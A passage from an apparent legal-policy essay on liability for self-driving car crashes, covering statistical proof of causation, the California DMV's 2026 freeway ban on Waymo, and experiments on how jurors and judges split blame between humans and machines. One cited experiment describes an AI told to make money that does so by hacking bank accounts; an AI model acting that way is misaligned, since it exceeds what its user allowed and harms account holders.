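- a programming error that stops the system from working as intended, and in most cases a hack
- failing to warn buyers about the risk of a crash that remains
- designing the car to protect its occupants at the expense of people outside it

Under this rule, the pedestrian on the dark road would have a claim if a bug had frozen the camera image, but probably not if the software was working as intended and misjudged her path. That distinction is hard to apply to a trained network because nobody wrote down how it should respond to every pedestrian.

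Geistfeld's rule has advantages. A jury normally sees one terrible crash and none of the crashes the same software prevented, so it may condemn a design that has saved many lives. A company that met the standard would also know roughly what liability to expect and wouldn't have to defend its whole design again after each crash.

But a fleet can be twice as safe as human drivers and still have a flaw that the company could easily fix. If a software change costing $5 per car would prevent a tenth of the fleet's remaining crashes, a jury applying the ordinary risk-utility test could find the unchanged software defective. Geistfeld's threshold could protect the company from that finding, which would give it less reason to make the change.

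Proving that a fleet is twice as safe before it goes on sale is also hard. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles. Even if a company's test cars had no such crashes, they would have to drive about 35 million miles before the 95% range excluded a rate above half the benchmark. For fatal crashes, the distance would be about 335 million miles, more than Waymo has driven, based on the human rate in the insurance researchers' data. A company would therefore have to rely on minor crashes or simulations. Waymo's record passes the test in the insurance study, since even the top of the range, 0.40, makes its cars 2.5 times as safe, but Waymo gathered that evidence after putting its cars on the road.

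### Why a good average does not settle one case

Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 crashes a year, and the automated cars that replace them have 20. Most of the human crashes involve alcohol, speeding or phones, and the automated cars avoid nearly all of these. But 15 of their 20 crashes are the kind a competent human driver avoids, such as driving into a parked fire engine.

The company's cars have cut crashes by 80%, but a competent driver would have avoided three quarters of the crashes they still have. The fleet record compares the cars with average drivers, while a negligence case compares the driving in one crash with what a reference driver would have done. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating the human rate doesn't make a fleet "safe", and Koopman and Widen argue that a good record doesn't excuse a careless act.

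### The probability of causation

Courts do sometimes use statistics about groups to decide what caused one person's injury. In cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, experts use a formula from epidemiology:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

RR is the relative risk, the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who weren't. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people get an illness without exposure to a chemical, and 30 in every 100,000 get it with exposure, so the relative risk is 3. Of the 30 illnesses, 10 would have happened anyway and 20 are extra, so the chance that the chemical caused any one of the 30 is 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%.

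When the relative risk is exactly 2, the probability is 50%. Some courts have therefore required evidence that an exposure more than doubled the risk. The Ninth Circuit did so in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, where families blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. For the night-time crash, the formula gives the same answer as the earlier calculation. With an inattentive supervisor, the software fault made a crash 30 times as likely, so the probability is 29 ÷ 30, or about 97%.

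A company might hope to use the formula in its own defence. Waymo's relative risk in the insurance study is 0.32, which gives:

(0.32 − 1) ÷ 0.32 ≈ −2.1

When the relative risk is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. The formula assumes that an exposure only adds harm, but automation prevents some crashes and causes others. In the invented city, the automated cars might have prevented 95 of the 100 crashes that human drivers would have had and added 15 new ones. The formula uses only the net change, a fall of 80, which could also have happened if automation had caused none of the 20 remaining crashes, or all of them. So a relative risk below 1 doesn't show that automation is unlikely to have caused a particular crash.

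A narrower comparison can be more useful than the fleet's overall record, which could remain excellent while one type of crash becomes more common. Suppose a company's cars hit pedestrians at unlit crossings twice per 10 million miles, and the rate rises to six after a software update. The relative risk of the update is 3, so if the roads, weather and traffic stayed much the same, there is a 67% chance that the update caused any given one of the later crashes.

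### Why courts distrust bare statistics

In the invented city, 15 of the 20 victims were in crashes that a competent driver would have avoided. A victim who knew nothing else about her crash could say there was a 75% chance that the car had driven badly. That seems to meet the more-likely-than-not standard, but a court would probably want more evidence.

In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman off the road at night in Massachusetts, and she couldn't identify it. Only one company had a license to run buses on that street. The state's highest court still rejected her claim against the company, because showing that the bus was probably the company's wasn't enough.

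One reason for this caution is that relying on a group statistic gives every case in the group the same result. If 75% were enough for liability, the company would have to pay all 20 victims, including the five whose crashes nobody could have avoided. If its 80% reduction in crashes were a defence, it would pay none of them. Either way, what the car did in a particular crash would not affect the result, so the company would have little reason to make its cars drive more carefully in a particular situation or to preserve the logs.

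Critics reply that all evidence is uncertain, and that courts accept eyewitnesses even though one who is right 75% of the time is no more reliable than a 75% statistic. But a witness's report usually depends on what happened. If the car had braked in time, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the fleet statistic would have been the same. The critics' argument is stronger when no better evidence exists. After most robotaxi crashes, the car's own recording provides better evidence, and a court would have good reason to be suspicious of a company that offered its fleet average but withheld the video.

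American evidence rules generally prevent a human driver from using 30 years without an accident to show that he was careful on the day he hit someone. A fleet's record is easier to justify as evidence when the dispute is about the car's design, because every car in the fleet has the same design. The record can also show what the company knew.

### California stops Waymo's freeway driving

Regulators can also judge a fleet by how it handles one kind of situation, rather than by its average record. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The DMV said such incidents kept recurring despite earlier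 restrictions and attempts to fix the problem. It also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where video showed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

The order applies to both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, one for its public service and one for testing (MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff in the car, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

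Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems. The order was still in force in the latest reports, from November 18, and Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway rides. *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the restriction would stay until Waymo proved it had fixed the problems.

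Waymo emphasised that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, which also means they would not appear in its crash record, however often they happened. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it is little help in judging freeway driving. A car that handles city junctions very well may still fail to recognise a lane that workers closed an hour ago, and at freeway speed the first collision could kill someone.

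Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association, had earlier argued for the opposite approach. Responding to the insurance researchers' study, he said these technologies should be judged on "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not on a viral video or an isolated incident (Smart Cities Dive). His warning is sensible for the Highway 280 video but less persuasive for the construction zones, where the DMV was responding to a repeated mistake by cars that share the same software.

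The order could still increase the risk for some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway. Nobody can yet say by how much, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison with human drivers on freeways. It says it has driven too few freeway miles to make one.

The DMV could restrict Waymo's permits without finding that Waymo had injured anyone or that its cars were worse than human drivers on average. A road worker hit by a Waymo in a closed lane could try to use the DMV's order to show that the company knew about the problem, but, as with a traffic notice, she would still have to prove her case.

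## How the public and jurors assign blame

If a road worker's claim against Waymo went to trial, jurors would decide what percentage of the fault was the company's. Most injury claims settle before trial, but jurors still affect the settlements, because each side bargains based on what it thinks a jury would do. Avery (2022) points out in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that insurers will change their offers if they learn that the average juror mostly blames the driver, or mostly blames the machine.

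Suppose a victim has lost $2 million, and a carmaker thinks there is a 60% chance that a jury will find it liable. If it expects the jury to assign it 30% of the fault, and it owes only its own share, its expected payment is:

0.6 × 0.3 × $2 million = $360,000

If a trial would also cost it $200,000, it should be willing to settle for up to $560,000. If it expects jurors to assign it 50% of the blame, that figure rises to $800,000.

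Researchers have run many experiments on how people assign blame after self-driving car crashes. In some, people blame the human more than the machine, and in others they blame the machine more.

### When the person and the car both make mistakes

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. The backup watched and could override the main driver. In one story, the main driver headed straight for a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the pedestrian died.

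In the first study, 786 people each read about one type of car. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were so similar that the researchers combined them.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
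| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row describes a setup like a Tesla with Autopilot on. The machine's rating there is 11 points lower than when its backup was another machine, although it made the same mistake. The human's rating hardly changed with the type of partner. A second study of 779 people also found that participants blamed the human supervisor about 11 points more than the car or its manufacturer. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars.

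A participant could give both drivers 100, so these ratings aren't shares of fault. If we scale the ratings in the third row to add up to 100%, the human gets 56% and the machine 44%. The *Benavides* jury assigned 67% to the driver, but he had also been pressing the accelerator.

Avery found a much larger difference when the car handed over control before the crash. Thirty people eligible for jury service read 16 crash reports, which varied in how difficult the conditions were, how much recent practice the driver had had and how long he had been in control. On a scale from 0 (definitely the human's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average answer was 12.5. The average was also 12.5 when a new group of 30 compared the human with the AI's developers, and 15.4 when another 30 compared the human with the company. Another 35 people gave much the same answers whether they were asked about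 fault, blame, proximate cause or legal liability, although the law distinguishes between them.

Some of this blame was reasonable, because in some reports the human had been driving for half an hour or more when he crashed. But the average was below 28 for each of the 16 reports in the first group, including those in which he had taken over only moments or minutes before the crash.

In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to step in, but still mainly blamed the driver. These results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although Avery notes that ordinary participants had no reason to want to protect the technology.

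Avery thinks people look for someone who has done something morally wrong, and describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that shows how this can affect judgments about causes. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to, and later the receptionist needs a pen and has none. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the shortage and the assistant didn't. A supervisor looking at his phone has broken a rule, like the professor, but few people would say that software did something immoral when it failed to recognise a pedestrian.

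### When only the car makes a mistake

Peng Liu and Yong Du found a bias against automation. Participants blamed an automated system and its manufacturer more for causing a crash than they blamed a human driver who caused one, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. They also considered the automation's crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed, and thought the victim should receive more money. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative emotions, which increase blame.

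Judges show a similar bias. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. In the first study's scenario, a taxi hit a jaywalker who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had dazzled the human driver in one version and the sensors of a driverless taxi in the other. On average, the judges assigned 43% of the fault to the human driver and 52% to the driverless taxi.

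In Minnesota and Ohio, two of the states where the judges worked, a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing, so a difference of nine percentage points can determine whether she gets any money. If her losses were $100,000, she would get nothing from a judge who assigned 43% of the fault to the human driver, but $52,000 from one who assigned 52% to the driverless taxi.

In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and a different group of judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. The injuries were identical, but the average award was $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a human drove it. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each group. Judges were about half as likely to award nothing when the taxi was driverless (6% versus 13%).

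The difference in fault may be partly justified. A human driver dazzled for a moment has had bad luck, whereas a company could have tested its sensors against glare before putting the taxi on the road. The difference in damages is harder to justify, since compensation for pain and suffering is supposed to depend on the injury.

### Why the results conflict

Participants in the two studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues' participants compared a human and a machine that had both failed in the same car, while Liu and Du's participants judged crashes with a single culprit. Someone could think a software error is worse than the same error by a human, and still blame a human supervisor more than the software when the supervisor had a chance to correct the error. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that both reactions come from high expectations of automation, which make people less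 forgiving of automation that fails alone and of a human who misuses it.

This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Awad and colleagues also tested crashes where only one driver was at fault. The main driver was on a safe course, and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. People gave a machine that did this a rating of 84 and a human 87, so they were no harsher towards the machine.

Other details of the crash probably matter too. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people blamed the automated car more than a human driver in five of six scenarios. In the exception, the driver had a chance to see the danger coming, and perhaps participants thought a human would be better at anticipating it. *Not All Mistakes Are Judged Alike*, an experiment with 800 people, compared fatal and minor mistakes and found that the severity of the error can also change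 the result. In a third study by Awad and colleagues, 973 people judged cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the extra blame for humans disappeared.

If these patterns carry over to real juries, they would help companies that sell driver assistance and hurt those that run driverless taxis. A carmaker could blame the person supervising the system for failing to intervene, but a taxi company would have nobody in the driver's seat to share the blame.

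### Who chose the harmful action

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado (2026), suggests that people put most of the blame on whoever chose the harmful action. In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, one group read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, and they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

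By analogy, someone who only tells a car where to go should get less blame for a crash than someone who tells it to speed. The analogy is loose, because hacking a bank is a deliberate crime and most crashes are accidents. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause. So a lawyer defending a supervisor might benefit from telling the jury a lot about the people who designed the software.

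A person's job can matter more than who was controlling the car. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed while nobody on board had to steer or use the pedals (*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*).

| Most responsible | Normal driving | Emergency driving |
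|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Most respondents blamed people in their own profession, even though the crew might be treating a patient at the time. They may have been thinking of their professional duty to everyone on the road. One respondent wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on. The survey was small, was limited to one station, and covered operational responsibility, not legal liability.

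### Blaming a car that was not at fault

Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that some people blame automated cars for crashes that somebody else caused, and explained this by counterfactual thinking. When people imagine how a crash might have been avoided, they tend to change whatever stands out, and a driverless car stands out more than an ordinary one. Suppose a human driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. People may wonder whether the taxi could have detected the other car and moved out of the way, but they would be less likely to wonder this about a human taxi driver. Once they have imagined the taxi preventing the crash, they are more likely to hold its company liable.

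Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study with a similar result. Another car clearly caused the crash, and participants who had been driving manually blamed that car, but those using an automated system blamed the system. This tendency could help explain why a company would settle a weak claim, as GM did with the San Francisco motorcyclist.

It is sometimes reasonable to ask what the automated car could have done. If it had three seconds to avoid the other car and an empty lane beside it, a court might reasonably expect it to move. But it is a mistake to conclude that the car should have avoided the crash because it could have, without asking whether a careful driver or a well-designed system would have done so.

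Counterfactual thinking also can't explain all blame. Carro and Lagnado asked participants how likely the bank losses would have been without the user's contribution and without the AI's. When the user had ordered the hacking, the answers were about the same for both, yet participants gave the user nearly twice as much blame.

### When jurors cannot blame the software

Most of these experiments let people blame the machine, but a real jury can't order software to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame when people must assign it to someone else. They gave 199 Americans a short training in negligence law, covering lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two cases of harm involving generative AI rather than cars, such as a chatbot's diet plan that made someone ill.

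At first, participants could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company providing the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the company had supplied the AI. The victim's share rose by 15 percentage points, so under ordinary comparative fault the victim would recover $15,000 less on a $100,000 loss.

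When the AI was removed as a party, the victim or user took on some of its share of the blame in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Often this was only because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage, but in 27% the victim or user took on more than that would explain. If jurors in a car case behaved the same way, some of the blame they felt towards the software could fall on the supervisor or pedestrian instead of the manufacturer. The computer-driver law that Widen and Koopman propose would prevent this by making the company responsible for how the software drove.

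The experiment also shows that exact percentages of fault are unreliable, even though participants were fairly consistent about who was more at fault. Participants said whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When one party ranked higher than another on these points, it received at least as much fault 84% of the time. But when a participant gave two parties identical answers, their shares of the fault were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

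### From a questionnaire to a verdict

The experiments randomly assign people to different versions of a story, so they are good at showing whether one detail changes people's judgments. They are much worse at predicting what percentage of the blame a jury will assign. Awad and colleagues' participants read a few sentences, while the *Benavides* jurors watched the crash on video and heard from experts on both sides. Brief descriptions can also leave out facts that people need. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's damages study, 97 of the 436 judges gave no figure, and many wrote that they had too little information.

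Unlike jurors, participants didn't have to persuade one another, and nobody's money depended on their answers. Discussion might correct a first impression that the driver is always to blame or strengthen a view that most jurors already hold, and averages of individual answers can't show which would happen.

Real jurors may also know how the percentages they assign will affect the victim's compensation. In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained the financial rules and showed participants the resulting payments. Some rules had a threshold, such as one that gives the victim nothing if she is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules crossed the threshold, and nine of those changes helped the victim. One participant cut the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. None of the participants who crossed a threshold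 and explained their answer mentioned the money.

The car experiments are also getting old. Awad and colleagues collected their main data in 2017, and Rachlinski and Wistrich published theirs in 2022, when few people had ridden in a driverless taxi. Rachlinski and Wistrich thought the bias against automated cars might fade as the cars became common.

### Whether risk figures change people's judgments

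None of these experiments tested whether a reference driver changes how people divide the fault, and the evidence on accident rates is only indirect. Rachlinski and Wistrich told the judges that driverless and human-driven taxis had similar accident rates, and the judges still treated the driverless taxi more harshly. The judges might have been even harsher without that information, but the study can't show this because every judge received it.

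Explaining why a supervisor's job is hard may shift some blame from the human to the AI, though the evidence comes from a different setting. Avery asked 80 people about a judge who had followed an AI's recommendation and set bail too high. The scale again ran from 0 (the human's fault) to 100 (the AI's). The average was 38 among people who read nothing extra and 49 among those who first read that handovers from machines set people up to fail. However, the information was one-sided, and a real jury would probably also hear from an expert for the other side. Answers also varied more in the group that read it, so it may have made some people blame the judge more.

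A large South Korean experiment comes closer to testing safety information. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, had 6,200 people act as judges in traffic cases, each with a short animated video of the crash. The researchers varied whether the automated car predicted and avoided accidents better than human drivers or only as well, and whether it had safety technology, such as an infrared camera, that might have prevented the crash. Some participants first watched a video about how liability encourages companies to invest in safety. The experiment ended in March 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

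Telling people that a car is better than a human at avoiding accidents could work against the company, because they may then expect the car to have avoided the crash they are judging. A reference driver might reduce that problem by calculating what an attentive human could have done in the same crash. To test this, researchers could show mock juries the same crash video with or without the calculation and let them deliberate. For some juries, the calculation should show the attentive human stopping in time. If those jurors still became more lenient towards the company, the calculation would be impressing them without helping them judge the driving.
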